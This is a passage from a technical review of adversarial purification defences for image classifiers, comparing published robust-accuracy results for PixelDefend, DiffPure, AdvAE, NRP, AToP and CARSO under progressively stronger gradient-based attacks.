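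Combining 50 purifications makes the answer more stable, because it is almost certainly the label that most draws would give, whether that label is right or wrong. For DiffPure, this raised clean accuracy from 88.8% to 93.3%. Robust accuracy rose from 70.0% to 77.6% against L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, but fell slightly, from 43.5% to 41.8%, against L-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255. The method requires running an already slow purifier 50 times per image.

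### DiffPure under exact gradients

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that DiffPure's original robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 came from AutoAttack, which estimated gradients from the stochastic differential equation with the adjoint method. Later attacks lowered that figure considerably. Those in the table all used WideResNet-28-10 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

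| Evaluation of DiffPure | How the attack was computed | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack, adjoint method | 70.6% |
| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | Adjoint method with extra losses on partly denoised images | 46.9% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2024 | PGD with EOT, Lee and Kim's protocol | 46.8% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | PGD, exact gradients, 100 steps, 20 draws | 41.8% |

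Du and colleagues also tried AutoAttack's version of PGD, which sets the step size automatically, and measured a robust accuracy of 42.8%. With exact gradients and enough draws, the two procedures give nearly the same result. Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues had already found between 40% and 45% with a larger classifier, so several teams roughly agree. These figures are still upper bounds, unlike the certified accuracies from randomised smoothing.

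DiffPure did worse on ImageNet. Du and colleagues attacked 100 photographs with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, using 50 steps and 20 draws. Robust accuracy was 22% with a ResNet-50, compared with the 40.9% that Nie and colleagues had reported, and 34% with a WideResNet-50-2, compared with 44.4%. A sample of 100 leaves an uncertainty of eight or nine points either way, but the gap for the ResNet-50 is much larger than that.

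The largest drop involved the purifier with 1,500 steps, which uses an *energy-based model*. This is a network U that gives plausible images a low energy, and the purifier repeatedly moves the image towards lower energy while adding a little noise:

x ← x − (η²/2) · ∇U(x) + η · z.

Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks of 8/255 was 54.9% in the original evaluation, which used BPDA with EOT. Du and colleagues measured 6.1% using exact gradients, 100 steps and 20 draws.

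However, they had to change the purifier to do this. The Jacobian of each step is I − (η²/2) · ∇²U, where ∇²U contains the network's second derivatives. The original network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, the Jacobian is the identity, and the exact gradient equals the BPDA gradient. Du and colleagues therefore trained a new, smooth network. It kept 49.8% accuracy under BPDA and 6.1% under exact gradients. This strongly suggests that the original's robustness was also an illusion, but it doesn't prove it, because the two networks differ.

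### What protects DiffPure

DiffPure's remaining 42% robust accuracy is far above the 0% of an undefended classifier, but it may not come from removing the perturbation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested this by giving the attacker the exact random numbers the purifier uses. It concludes that diffusion purifiers rely mainly on randomness to avoid effective attacks and lack the ability to remove perturbations. This fits Nie and colleagues' earlier finding that robust accuracy dropped by 31 points when they removed the randomness from the denoising steps.

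No real attacker could predict fresh random numbers, so this experiment shows how the defence works, not its realistic robust accuracy. Protection from randomness is legitimate if it remains effective against EOT, as some of DiffPure's evidently does. But a defence that relies on randomness may leave the perturbation in the purified image, in a form that happens not to fool the classifier on that draw.

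Kang and colleagues came to a related conclusion by varying the number of diffusion steps on CIFAR-10, again with WideResNet-28-10 and a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, while robust accuracy was highest at a moderate number. They argue that short processes are weak because attackers can easily compute gradients through them. If that is right, some of the benefit of adding more noise came from making the attack harder to compute, and that benefit could disappear as attacks improve.

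### Why BPDA fails on diffusion purifiers

BPDA broke PixelDefend, but it is a poor test of DiffPure. When Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure with BPDA on CIFAR-10, using the same budget of 8/255 and 20 draws, the defence kept 86.1% accuracy, more than twice its accuracy under exact gradients. A diffusion purifier tested only with BPDA may have very little robustness.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the failure by measuring how purifiers change clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression return images close to the originals, so the identity function is a fair substitute for them. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes. The approximation g(x) ≈ x is then too crude at the scale of an attack, so the classifier's gradient at the purified image is an unreliable guide for changing the input.

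They instead use a small diffusion purifier as the substitute. It removes noise in only three steps, so exact gradients take little compute. They put this substitute in front of an ordinary ResNet-50, attacked the pair, and then tested the resulting images on the same classifier behind eight other purifiers. The attacker knew the classifier but had no access to the purifier in use, which places this setting between classifier-only and end-to-end attacks.

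The table shows the share of 500 ImageNet-style photographs that the system mislabelled, for five of the eight purifiers. The attacks had an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and those in the last two columns used 40 steps with five EOT draws. SSNI, from *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, adapts the amount of noise to each image, and ContrastDiff is another variant of diffusion purification.

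| Purifier | No attack | Classifier-only PGD | BPDA on the substitute | Exact gradients on the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6% | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 15.8% | 58.0% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

Classifier-only PGD barely affected the three diffusion purifiers, and most of the errors in that column would have occurred without an attack. With exact gradients on the substitute, the same purifiers failed on 58% to 91% of images. The average failure rate across all eight purifiers was 79.5%. Wang and colleagues give 80.4%, which includes the classifier with no purifier. SSNI spoiled the fewest clean images of the five but was the easiest of the diffusion purifiers to attack.

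Keeping the purifier secret therefore offers limited protection if the attacker can guess what type it is. A poor guess does weaken the attack. When Wang and colleagues used a mean filter as the substitute, the attack succeeded on only 7.4% of images purified by DiffPure. They kept the classifier the same throughout, so their experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work if both the purifier and the classifier were unknown.

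### Attacks outside the usual budgets

DiffBreak, an attack by Kassis and colleagues, makes smooth, gradual changes across an image instead of fine patterns. It limits these changes with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, rather than an L-infinity or L2 budget. *TARO* (2026) explains that such changes resemble natural variation in images, so a denoiser has difficulty removing them. In *TARO*'s test on CIFAR-10, with WideResNet-28-10 and 20 EOT draws, a newer version of DiffPure had 0.0% accuracy against DiffBreak.

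DiffBreak can change individual colour values by more than 8 levels, so that figure doesn't replace the 42% that DiffPure keeps under L-infinity attacks of 8/255. The outcome also depends on how much visible change the attacker can make. Wang and colleagues computed DiffBreak on their substitute purifier and limited it to an LPIPS distance of 0.0258, the same as their own attack produced. Against DiffPure, it succeeded on 53.0% of images, compared with 63.6% for their own attack.

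## Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier

End-to-end attacks cut PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% and DiffPure's to about 42% when each was used with an ordinary classifier. A purifier that weak could still be useful if it made an already robust classifier more robust. Song and colleagues claimed that PixelDefend did, and described its effect on adversarial training as synergistic.

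### PixelDefend's results with adversarial training

Song and colleagues adversarially trained two ResNets on CIFAR-10, one with examples from single-step FGSM and the other with examples from iterative BIM. They varied the size of the training perturbations up to 16 levels, with about 70% below 8. Every row of the table gives a ResNet's accuracy under the strongest attack they tried at each budget.

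| System | Clean | 2 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training | 91% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| BIM training | 87% | 74% | 32% | 6% |
| Feature squeezing | 84% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM training with feature squeezing | 86% | 55% | 2% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 85% | 71% | 46% | 24% |
| FGSM training with PixelDefend | 88% | 81% | 69% | 56% |
| FGSM training with Adaptive PixelDefend | 90% | 81% | 70% | 56% |

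Song and colleagues say in their abstract that PixelDefend raises accuracy under the strongest attack from 32% to 70%, but this comparison changes the training method as well as adding a purifier. The 32% is for a BIM-trained classifier alone, and the 70% is for PixelDefend combined with a classifier trained by a different defensive method. PixelDefend with an ordinary ResNet reached only 46%. They did not report results for PixelDefend in front of the BIM-trained classifier, although that classifier was much stronger than the one used in the combination.

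(The one-point advantage of the adaptive version means nothing. The paper lists a separate clean accuracy for each attack budget, and for the plain combination these are 88%, 88% and 86%. Clean images involve no attack, so the three figures should be identical. They probably come from different samples of test images.)

All these attacks were short and targeted only the classifier. BIM took ten steps at 8 levels and two steps at 2 levels. *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Holtz and Mishne, 2021) reports a 20-step PGD attack at 8 levels that also targeted only the classifier. PixelDefend kept 30% accuracy with a ResNet-18 and 39% with a WideResNet, while PGD training alone gave about 42% with either network. PixelDefend alone beats BIM training alone by 14 points in Song and colleagues' table, but this somewhat longer attack was enough to reverse that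 order.

The classifier-only attack also complicates the comparison between 46% and 69%, because it used each network's own gradients and so produced different images for the ordinary ResNet and the FGSM-trained one. Some of the 23-point difference may arise because PixelDefend removed the perturbations computed for the FGSM-trained network more easily. An ordinary VGG behind PixelDefend kept 61% accuracy at 8 levels, so changing the network had a sizeable effect even without adversarial training.

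The results on Fashion-MNIST suggest the same. At a budget of 25 levels, PixelDefend kept 74% accuracy with an ordinary ResNet, 76% with an FGSM-trained ResNet and 82% with an ordinary VGG. Switching to a VGG helped more than adversarial training did. Adaptive PixelDefend with the FGSM-trained ResNet did best, at 84%, but this was only two points higher than PixelDefend with the ordinary VGG.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, PixelDefend lowered the FGSM-trained classifier's accuracy against one attack, FGSM. At 8 levels, the classifier alone labelled 91% of FGSM images correctly, the same as for clean images. With PixelDefend in front, it labelled 68% correctly. BIM reduced the classifier alone to 7% accuracy, yet the combination did slightly better on BIM images (69%) than on FGSM images, so an attack's strength against the classifier alone was a poor guide to its strength against the combination.

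PixelDefend may have damaged something the classifier was using. A WideResNet that Shi and colleagues trained on FGSM examples labelled 92% of FGSM images correctly but only 72% of clean ones. They attribute such results to *label leaking*, in which a network learns to infer the correct label from the perturbation. Song and colleagues tried to prevent this by generating training examples from the network's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so label leaking may not be the explanation here. But the drop from 91% to 68% shows that a purifier can make an adversarially trained classifier less accurate against an attack it already handles.

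Feature squeezing gave much weaker results. Song and colleagues reduced the images to 32 levels per colour and applied a 2 × 2 median filter. Adding FGSM training raised accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2 levels to 55%, well above either defence alone. They concluded, correctly, that the two worked better together, but BIM training without a purifier beat the combination at all three budgets. At 8 levels, the combination kept 85% accuracy under DeepFool and 83% under Carlini–Wagner but only 2% under BIM, so testing without BIM would have made it look like an excellent defence.

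### Does a robust classifier tolerate imperfect purification?

Song and colleagues' explanation, that adversarially trained networks tolerate what purification leaves behind, is only a hypothesis, but their results with random noise give it some support. Random changes of up to 16 levels lowered the ordinary ResNet's accuracy from 92% to 76%, the FGSM-trained one's from 91% to 84%, and the BIM-trained one's from 87% to 86%. PixelDefend can also alter a colour value by up to 16 levels, so a classifier that loses little accuracy under random changes of this size should be less affected by PixelDefend's errors.

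Shi and colleagues relied on a similar effect in their purifier, SOAP, which cleans an image in a few large steps and leaves some noise behind. They added random noise to the classifier's training images, which they say makes the classifier robust to this leftover noise. They use this to explain why a few large steps worked better than many small ones, but did not test the explanation separately.

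However, a classifier's tolerance of random changes is weak evidence that it will tolerate changes chosen by an attacker. At 16 levels, the BIM-trained classifier was 86% accurate under random noise but only 6% accurate under BIM.

After purification, the image differs from the original by

e = g(x′) − x.

A classifier-only attacker chooses x′ without considering the purifier, so PixelDefend may break up the pattern and make e behave more like noise, which a robust classifier can tolerate. An end-to-end attacker chooses x′ based on the e it produces. The tolerance hypothesis can therefore explain the gains Song and colleagues measured, but it gives no reason to expect them to survive an attack on the whole system.

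Song and colleagues tried to attack PixelDefend end to end, but the gradients vanished and the attack returned images identical to the originals, taking about ten hours to produce 100 of them. Because the images were unchanged, accuracy under this attack is the same as clean accuracy.

### The 2018 attack on the combination

Athalye and colleagues tested the pairing that Song and colleagues had left out, with PixelDefend in front of a classifier adversarially trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, which uses iterative attacks. They attacked the whole system with BPDA, which replaces the purifier's gradient with a simpler one, and found that PixelDefend added no robustness over the classifier alone. They reported 47% accuracy under attack for that classifier, at a budget of 0.031 (8 levels).

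They report the finding in a single sentence and don't give the combination's accuracy, so it may have equalled the classifier's own accuracy or been lower. The evidence is still much stronger than the evidence for a gain, because every successful attack produces an image within the perturbation budget that the complete system mislabels, and a better attack can only find more such images.

The result removes the main evidence that PixelDefend helps a robust classifier. It covers only one purifier, one dataset and one budget, so it doesn't rule out that purification could help in other cases.

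In the same study, another defence, thermometer encoding, made adversarial training less effective. Buckman and colleagues proposed this encoding in 2018 to replace each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, like the rising column of a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The classifier has to learn to read the encoded images, so this isn't a purifier in the sense used here. But like a purifier, it changes the input before classification, and its designers combined it with adversarial training.

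Buckman and colleagues reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with thermometer encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added. Ordinary gradients can't pass through the encoding, so they designed their own attack to generate training examples and test the defence. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using the gradient of a smooth version of the encoding. Accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and 30% for the combination, well below the 47% for adversarial training without the encoding.

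They attribute the loss to the classifier's training, which had taught it to resist Buckman and colleagues' relatively weak attack but left it unable to adapt to a stronger one. An earlier warning sign was that adversarial examples made for a separate model reduced the combination's accuracy to 67%, below the 80% it kept against the attack that used its own weights. Putting a finished purifier in front of a robust classifier can't cause this particular problem, because the classifier has already been trained. Retraining the classifier afterwards can cause it, if the attack used in training handles the purifier badly.

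### When adding a purifier is safe

There is a simple condition under which the combination must work. Suppose the classifier f is right about every image within a distance r of the original image x. The system f(g(x)) then resists every attack with budget ε if

‖g(x′) − x‖ ≤ r for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

For every permitted x′ the attacker might submit, the purifier must return an image that f labels correctly. A purifier doesn't meet this condition if it only brings images closer to their originals on average, or only does so for the attacks someone has tried.

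PixelDefend can change each pixel by up to 16 levels, so after an attack of up to 8 levels, the purified image can differ from the original by up to 24. A classifier trained to resist changes of 8 levels isn't guaranteed to resist changes of 24, or even the changes of up to 16 that PixelDefend can make to an unattacked image.

Training a more robust classifier wouldn't make this guarantee useful. If f classified every image within 24 levels correctly, it would already resist attacks of 8 levels without PixelDefend. Adding the two limits together can show that a purifier doesn't harm an extremely robust classifier, but it can't show that the purifier helps.

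The distance bound that Nie and colleagues proved for DiffPure has the same limitation, because it is never smaller than the attacker's perturbation.

To show that a purifier helps, one would have to show that it always returns an image closer to the original than the attacker could otherwise place it, or at least closer in the directions that affect the classifier's output. Taking Song and colleagues' figures for the BIM-trained classifier at face value, accuracy would rise from 32% to at least 74% if a purifier brought every image attacked at 8 levels back to within 2 levels of the original. But accuracy could fall to 6% if the purifier let the attacker move images to any point 16 levels away.

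Colour reduction can either erase or enlarge an attacker's change to a colour value, depending on the original value. Rounding to 4-bit colour erases any change of 8 levels to a value that starts at 119, which is one of the values 4-bit colour permits, but it can double the same change to a value that starts at 120. A photograph contains thousands of values of both kinds, and the attacker can concentrate on those where rounding enlarges the change.

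A purifier can fail the condition and still help, because f may also be right about many images beyond the distance r. In that case, whether the combination is worthwhile depends on how many images it gains and loses:

robust accuracy of f(g(x)) = robust accuracy of f(x) + share gained − share lost.

Gained images are those on which some attack fools the classifier alone but no attack fools the combination. Lost images are those on which the classifier alone is robust but the combination isn't, including any that the purifier causes to be misclassified without an attack. Athalye and colleagues found no additional robustness, which could mean that the purifier changes almost nothing or that its gains and losses cancel out.

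### Why the separate scores can't be multiplied

It is tempting to estimate the accuracy of a combination from the accuracies of its parts. PixelDefend originally kept 46% accuracy with an ordinary classifier, and adversarial training alone kept 47% in Athalye and colleagues' study. If an attack had to defeat both defences, and they failed independently, the combination would keep

1 − (1 − 0.46) × (1 − 0.47) ≈ 71%.

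With the 9% that PixelDefend kept under an end-to-end attack, the same formula gives about 52%. Athalye and colleagues found no improvement on 47%.

The 71% is only coincidentally close to the 70% that Song and colleagues reported for their best combination. They used the FGSM-trained classifier, which kept 0% accuracy on its own, so the formula would have predicted 46% for their system. That 46% is lower than the system's accuracy under the classifier-only attack and higher than its accuracy under the end-to-end attack.

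One problem is that the formula describes a system that succeeds if either defence does. A purifier and a classifier work in sequence, so the classifier sees only the purified image and can't return to the original if the purifier has made things worse. The 46% figure also measures PixelDefend working with one particular ResNet, not the purifier alone. The same images may also be difficult for both defences, perhaps because they are unusual examples of their class.

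A more basic mistake is to treat the perturbation as random, when the attacker chooses it. An attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8 levels up or down has 17 choices for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, or roughly 17³⁰⁷² possible perturbations. Suppose one in a hundred defeats the purifier, one in a hundred defeats the classifier, and the two are independent. Only one in 10,000 would defeat both, but the attacker would still have an astronomical number to choose from and would need only one. Robust accuracy measures the share of images for which no such perturbation exists, not the share of perturbations that fail.

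An experiment in the appendix to Nie and colleagues' paper shows the advantage of attacking both parts together. They used DiffPure with an ordinary WideResNet on CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Target of the attack | Accuracy of the system |
|---|---|
| Classifier only | 89.6% |
| Diffusion model only | 85.0% |
| Diffusion model and classifier together | 75.9% |

The attack on the diffusion model tried to make the purified image as different as possible from the input, ignoring the label. This is a reasonable way to disrupt a purifier, but many large changes leave the label intact. The joint attack could search for changes that the purifier would preserve or enlarge and that would also make the classifier mislabel the image. The classifier-only test used a different collection of attacks from the other two, so the comparison isn't exact. In later tests with exact gradients,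 DiffPure's accuracy was far lower than any of these figures.

### Diffusion purifiers with robust classifiers

Nie and colleagues call DiffPure orthogonal to adversarial training and tested the two together on CIFAR-10. The robust classifier was a large WideResNet that Rebuffi and colleagues had trained with extra data. On a sample of test images, adversarial training alone gave 68.6% accuracy under L-infinity attacks of 8/255 and 81.4% under L2 attacks of 0.5. DiffPure with an ordinary classifier of the same size gave about 71% and 80.6%. Nie and colleagues report that combining DiffPure with adversarial training improved robust accuracy under both norms, but they show the gains only in a chart, without numbers. They recommend adding DiffPure to existing robust classifiers.

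The attack was AutoAttack, using gradients from the adjoint method, which are unreliable. Attacks with exact gradients have since reduced DiffPure's L-infinity accuracy to between 40% and 45%. The accuracy of the robust classifier alone doesn't need this correction, because attacking it doesn't involve the diffusion model.

In 2022, the two defences seemed about equally strong, so it was natural to ask whether they would be stronger together. DiffPure is now about 25 points behind, so the experiment needs to show whether adding it improves a robust classifier. A robust classifier would very probably improve a system that uses DiffPure, simply by replacing a fragile one. It is much less clear that DiffPure would improve the robust classifier, and this can't be determined from Nie and colleagues' chart. Their appendices add classifier-only and black-box attacks on DiffPure, but with ordinary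 classifiers.

A purifier may help a robust classifier more against attacks that differ from those used in training. Under the larger L2 attacks that Li and colleagues tried, DiffPure with an ordinary classifier kept about 60% accuracy, roughly twice as much as classifiers with L-infinity training, so a purifier has much more room to help. A fair test would compare the combination with each part alone, because 60% accuracy would be a large improvement on the robust classifier but no better than DiffPure with an ordinary one. Nie and colleagues' test of the combination doesn't cover this case, because it uses the standard attacks that the robust classifiers were built to resist.

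Khalili and colleagues tested LightPure, their fast purifier for mobile devices, in a similar way. They compared an adversarially trained classifier on its own, LightPure with an ordinary classifier, and LightPure with the adversarially trained classifier. The combination was slightly more robust and slightly less accurate on clean images. They attribute the lower clean accuracy to LightPure disturbing the image and adversarial training disturbing the classifier.

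They tested the combination only against grey-box attacks, which they define in two ways. In one, the attacker has the classifier's gradients but knows nothing about the purifier. In the other, the attacker knows how both parts are built but has to prepare the attack on a different purifier and classifier. Neither is an end-to-end attack on the system in use, so the small gain has the same limitation as Song and colleagues' 69%.

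Khalili and colleagues argue that grey-box attacks are the most realistic for cars and drones, because an attacker would need physical access to the machine to read the purifier's internal values, and could then do more direct harm. Their plan to publish their code weakens this argument, because an attacker who can download the purifier doesn't need physical access. They ran end-to-end attacks on LightPure with ordinary classifiers, using full gradients because they considered the adjoint method unreliable, so they could have attacked LightPure with an adversarially trained classifier in the same way.

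*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), by Croce, Gowal and colleagues, is a broader and less encouraging study. It examined defences that do extra computation on each image as it arrives, adjusting either the image or the classifier. Many purifiers belong to this group. None of the defences tested clearly improved on conventional robust classifiers, and some made the classifier they were added to easier to attack. The group also includes defences that aren't purifiers, so these results don't rule out a gain from a particular purifier.

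A convincing test of DiffPure or LightPure with a robust classifier would attack the combination using exact gradients through the purifier, averaged over enough random draws. It should also try the perturbations that fool the classifier alone, since some of them may survive purification. Neither Nie and colleagues' test nor Khalili and colleagues' meets these requirements. (CARSO, which trains a purifier to suit a particular robust classifier, raises different questions.)

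Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 512 images, so an accuracy near 68% has a standard error of about two points. If someone compared only the average accuracies with and without the purifier, a gain of two or three points could easily be chance. Counting the attacked images classified correctly only with the purifier, and those classified correctly only without it, would make a small difference easier to detect. It would also show whether the purifier was weakening the classifier on images that had been safe without it.

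## Training the purifier to suit the classifier

PixelDefend and DiffPure were trained only on clean images, so their training did not prepare them for an attack on the purifier and the classifier together. Other designers have kept the classifier's weights fixed but trained the purifier on adversarial examples or with signals from the classifier. They give up some of the independence that makes purifiers convenient, hoping to gain robustness.

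### An early warning

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on handwritten digits from MNIST. It learned to turn adversarial examples back into the originals and to return clean images unchanged. When attacks targeted only the classifier, the autoencoder reduced the share of attacked images that were mislabelled from practically all to between 2% and 9%, even when it had learned from adversarial examples made for a different network.

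Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and classifier as a single network, looking for the smallest perturbations that would fool it on at least 99% of images. The table gives the average distortion needed, so a higher figure means a more robust network.

| Classifier | Alone | Behind the autoencoder | Trained with a smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
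| Two layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| One layer of 400 units | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional network | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

The autoencoder made every classifier easier to attack, reducing the distortion needed to fool it by 40% to 60%. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder had more blind spots than the classifier because it was trained without regard to the classification task. An autoencoder trained only to remove random noise had the same weakness.

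They concluded that the whole network should be trained together, and proposed a smoothness penalty (last column). The training loss becomes

L(f(x), y) + Σⱼ λⱼ · ‖∂hⱼ / ∂hⱼ₋₁‖,

where hⱼ is the output of layer j. The added terms are large when a small change to a layer's input causes a large change in its output. The penalty raised the necessary distortion by 8% to 27% and increased the error rate on clean images by half a percentage point at most. However, it applies to the classifier's own training, so this remedy gives up even the weakest kind of model-agnosticism, fixed weights. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, adds that many stronger attacks have appeared since Gu and Rigazio tested these networks.

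### Adversarial training for an autoencoder

HGD, the 2018 denoiser, learned from adversarial examples that its designers had computed in advance against the classifier alone, so its training set contained no attacks on the pair. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, generated new end-to-end attacks throughout training instead. Their purifier, AdvAE, has weights φ chosen to solve

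min over φ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(g(x + δ)), y) + λ · D(g(x), x) ].

The first part of the training objective is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, except that training adjusts the purifier g and leaves the classifier f fixed. The second part penalises changes to clean images. Li, Xiao and colleagues set its weight λ to 1 on CIFAR-10 and left the penalty out on MNIST, where clean accuracy was high without it.

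The table compares AdvAE with HGD and with ordinary adversarial training under end-to-end PGD. The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 98.3% | 1.3% | 83.3% | 9.7% |
| AdvAE | 99.1% | 94.8% | 63.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 99.5% | 97.2% | 71.1% | 48.2% |

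Training against the pair evidently made a large difference. But AdvAE lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 26 points from 89.2%, and did worse than adversarial training of the classifier on both measures. The CIFAR-10 attack also used only ten steps and the same settings as in training, so a longer attack would probably reduce the robust accuracies further.

(They also report 82.7% accuracy on MNIST under a Carlini–Wagner attack with no stated limit on distortion. That figure probably reflects the attack's settings more than the defence.)

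AdvAE is neither independent of the classifier nor attack-agnostic in the sense of using no adversarial examples, but its designers hoped to do adversarial training only once and reuse the purifier with other classifiers. On MNIST, this partly worked. Accuracy under PGD fell from 94.8% to between 88% and 91% with three other convolutional networks, and to 71.8% with a network that had no convolutional layers. Training the autoencoder with three classifiers at once raised accuracy with the non-convolutional network to 85.4%. The designers left transfer on CIFAR-10 to future work.

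### Replacing the classifier's labels with features

AdvAE needs labels and gradients from the classifier it will protect. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, avoid both by using the internal features of another network, a VGG trained on ImageNet whose weights stay fixed. For each clean image x, their attack looks for the x′ that maximises

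Δ(x, x′) = average of |F(x) − F(x′)|, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

F denotes the features from one of the VGG's middle layers. The attack starts from a noisy copy of x because the difference would otherwise start at zero and provide no direction to follow. It needs no labels because its objective is only to change the features, not to cause any particular mistake.

The purifier, called the Neural Representation Purifier (NRP), learns to undo these changes. Its loss is

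L = Δ(x, g(x′)) + 0.01 · ‖g(x′) − x‖₂ + 0.005 · L_critic.

The first term restores the features, the second restores the colour values, and the third rewards images that a critic network, trained alongside the purifier, cannot distinguish from clean ones. Without the feature term, training did not converge to a useful purifier. NRP has no direct connection from input to output, because the perturbation could pass through one. For CIFAR-10, AdvAE takes the opposite approach and adds connections that carry fine detail past the compressed middle of the network, because the purified images were too blurred without them.

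Naseer and colleagues trained NRP on 25,000 everyday photographs and present it as a component that can be used for classification, segmentation and object detection without further training. In their main result, it cut the success rate of a translation-invariant ensemble attack to 31.9%, compared with 82.6% for the best earlier defence. That attack computes perturbations on several other networks and relies on them transferring to the target. It is a difficult black-box test, but it doesn't measure how well NRP would work against an attacker who could compute gradients through it.

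NRP is almost independent of the classifier it protects, but it depends on adversarial examples made in a particular way. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) presents a later transfer attack that generates perturbations with autoencoders trained on few images. It reports higher success rates than earlier methods against convolutional networks and vision transformers protected by NRP.

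### AToP: fine-tuning a generative purifier

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, start with a generative purifier that already works and fine-tune it for a classifier. They first damage the image at random, which is meant to break up any perturbation, and the purifier then fills in what is missing. They tried three kinds of damage:

- Hide random patches covering a quarter of the image.
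- Add Gaussian noise, then hide random patches.
- Add noise and repeat the masking four times with different patches, so that the purifier regenerates every pixel.

Fine-tuning adds a classification loss to the purifier's original one:

L = L_original + 0.1 · L_classifier.

L_original rewards realistic images close to the clean ones. L_classifier is the fixed classifier's error on adversarial examples that have been generated with single-step FGSM and then purified. A purifier trained without L_classifier could produce a realistic image of the wrong class.

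On CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet-28-10 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255, fine-tuning raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.6% to 72.9% for a purifier based on a generative adversarial network (GAN), and from 44.7% to 59.2% for a masked autoencoder. On CIFAR-100, the gains were only 4.7 points for the GAN and 1.8 points for the autoencoder. The attack averaged gradients over random draws.

Further tests with a ResNet-18 help separate the effects of fine-tuning and random damage. With patches alone, the system had 0% accuracy under 1,000-step PGD before fine-tuning and 39.5% afterwards. Accuracy under single-step FGSM was 92.0%, so the purifier had the same weakness to multi-step attacks that Mądry and colleagues found in classifiers trained on single-step examples. With both patches and noise, accuracy under PGD was 68.0% before fine-tuning and 84.4% afterwards.

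That last figure is probably much too high, because Lin, Li and colleagues used BPDA with the identity function, which is a poor substitute for a purifier that regenerates missing parts of a noisy image, as it was for DiffPure. In another test, using PGD with EOT and an L2 budget of 1, fine-tuning the same system raised accuracy from 63.1% to 68.8%, apparently on the usual sample of 512 images. Most of the protection in that test came from the random damage.

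They also put AToP in front of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and report higher robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy. They show this only in a chart, as Nie and colleagues do for DiffPure with a robust classifier, and both results are equally hard to interpret without a reliable attack on the purifier and classifier together.

AToP's purifier is no longer independent of the classifier or trained only on clean images. Its designers argue that the random damage still protects against unfamiliar attacks, and they report 73.4% accuracy under L2 attacks with a budget of 1 and 56.4% under StAdv. These figures are slightly above those Nie and colleagues first reported for DiffPure, whose accuracy fell a long way under stronger attacks.

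Training time limits the approach. Generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning the GAN-based purifier on them took 62 seconds. The same process took 144 minutes with a diffusion model, about 140 times as long. At these rates, one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take 52 minutes with the GAN and five days with the diffusion model.

### CARSO: rebuilding the image from the classifier's activations

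The purifiers so far take an image and return another. Ballarin, Ansuini and Bortolussi (2025), in *Blending Adversarial Training and Representation-Conditional Purification via Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness*, propose a closer connection, called CARSO, in which the purifier receives only the classifier's response to the input:

1. An adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 reads the input, and the system records the activations of 26 of its layers.
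2. A generative network combines a compressed version of these activations with random numbers and produces a possible clean version of the image. It does this eight times, with different random numbers.
3. The same classifier scores all eight reconstructions.
4. A formula combines the scores into one answer.

The generative network is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, it has an encoder, which turns an image into a short random vector z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an image. Both also receive the classifier's activations c. If x is the clean image and x′ is the version that the classifier received, the loss is

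error(x̂, x) + KL( q(z | x′, c) ‖ N(0, I) ).

The first term compares the reconstruction x̂ with the clean image. The second keeps q, the encoder's distribution for z, close to a standard Gaussian, so the designers can discard the encoder after training and draw z at random. Each training batch mixes clean images with FGSM and PGD examples computed against the classifier, at the full budget and at half. Training on fewer kinds of attack produced a worse purifier.

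Ballarin and colleagues speculate that the activations describe an attack better than the image does, because they show how a small change to the image grows from layer to layer. The classifier computes the activations from the image, so they can't contain information that the image lacks, but they might make the image's information easier for a purifier to use.

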